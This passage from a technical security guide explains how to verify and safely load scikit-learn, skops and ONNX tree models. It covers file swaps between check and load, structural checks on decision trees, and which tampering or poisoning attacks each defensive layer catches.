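Skops and pickle files should be loaded with the same software versions used in training. scikit-learn does not support loading a model from another version and warns that doing so could give different results or crash. The library issues a warning when a pickled model's version differs from the installed one, which the loading script can treat as an error.

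The test inputs should describe made-up people, including some on either side of each threshold. The expected outputs need a signature too, or an intruder could replace them together with the model.

### When the file changes between check and load

Suppose a script verifies `model.skops` in a shared folder, then passes the file's path to skops, which opens the file again. If an intruder replaces the file between the two reads, the script loads a model it hasn't verified. As in the Vertex AI test, the swap can take less than a second, and an intruder can try again at every restart.

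To close this gap, the script can read the file into memory once, then verify and load that copy. skops has a `loads` function that accepts a model from memory. A private folder also works if no other account can change its contents, but there are several ways to reopen the gap by accident:

- **Links.** A file in the private folder may be only a link to a file in a shared one. ONNX models can also refer to separate data files, and ONNX's *External Data Security* describes how attackers could use links to make the software read or overwrite other files. A loader for tree models can usually reject links and external data altogether.
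- **Several workers.** A web service may start many processes that each open the model. Every process has to verify its own copy or receive the bytes that the first one verified.
- **Memory mapping.** joblib can leave large arrays on disk and read them as needed, which saves memory. If the model uses those arrays directly, a change to the file could affect predictions long after loading.

### Checking the trees

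The example tree has five nodes and two features. Node 0 leads to nodes 1 and 2, and node 2 leads to nodes 3 and 4. The table shows how a damaged or malicious file could break this structure.

| Check | File that fails | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Every child number refers to an existing node | Node 2 leads to node 400 | The program reads memory outside the tree |
| The tree contains no cycles | Node 2 leads back to node 0 if BMI is below 29 | The prediction for a 66-year-old with a BMI of 25 never finishes |
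| Every feature number is valid | Node 2 tests feature 7 | The program reads memory outside the patient's record |
| Every threshold is finite | The age threshold is "not a number" | Everyone goes the same way, whatever their age |
| Every leaf output is valid | A leaf gives a probability of 40 | One tree outweighs the rest of the forest |
| The number of trees is as expected | A forest of 100 trees has 101 | The extra tree changes the average |
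| The output has the expected shape | The model returns three probabilities for two classes | Other software may read the wrong value |

A script can find cycles by starting at the root, following every branch and marking each node it reaches. If it reaches a node that is already marked, the file has a cycle or two branches that share a node, and the script rejects the file. At the end, all five nodes should be marked. The script has to check that each child number is valid before following it, because an invalid one could crash the script.

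The rules differ slightly between formats. scikit-learn gives leaves a child number of −1, so the range check has to allow that value. It can also use an infinite threshold to separate missing values from all others, so a check that requires finite thresholds would wrongly reject such a model. ONNX keeps tests and leaves in separate lists, and a marker shows which list a child number refers to. The example tree has two tests and three leaves, with each list numbered from 0, so child number 2 can refer to a leaf but not to a test.

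The team should take the expected numbers of features, classes and trees from the signed deployment record. If the script took them from the model file, a file with 101 trees could also contain 101 as the expected number and pass the check.

### Attacks that pass every check

| What happened | Signature and version | Restricted loader | Structure | Test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder added code to a stored pickle file | **Rejected** | – | – | – |
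| A colleague signed a pickle file without noticing malicious code in it | Passes | **Rejected** | – | – |
| A faulty export wrote an invalid child number before signing | Passes | Passes | **Rejected** | – |
| An insider changed the age threshold from 60 to 80 before signing | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Rejected** if a test person is aged 60–79 with a BMI below 29 |
| An insider added a rule for people aged 70 to 72 before signing | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes unless a test person falls under the rule |

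The threshold change also passes if the insider made it before the team recorded the expected answers, because those answers come from the altered model. Someone who steals the signing key can add a narrow rule to a finished model and sign it again, although a pinned hash would stop the new file. A forest trained on falsified diagnoses can pass every check, since its trees are well formed and its predictions match the approved ones.

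Limited privileges reduce the damage that malicious code can do, but they do not correct a wrong prediction. An auditor can look for an edit made before signing by repeating the training with the recorded data, settings, seed and software versions, then comparing the trees node by node. This would reveal the rule for people aged 70 to 72, but not falsified training data, because retraining on the same data would produce the same trees.
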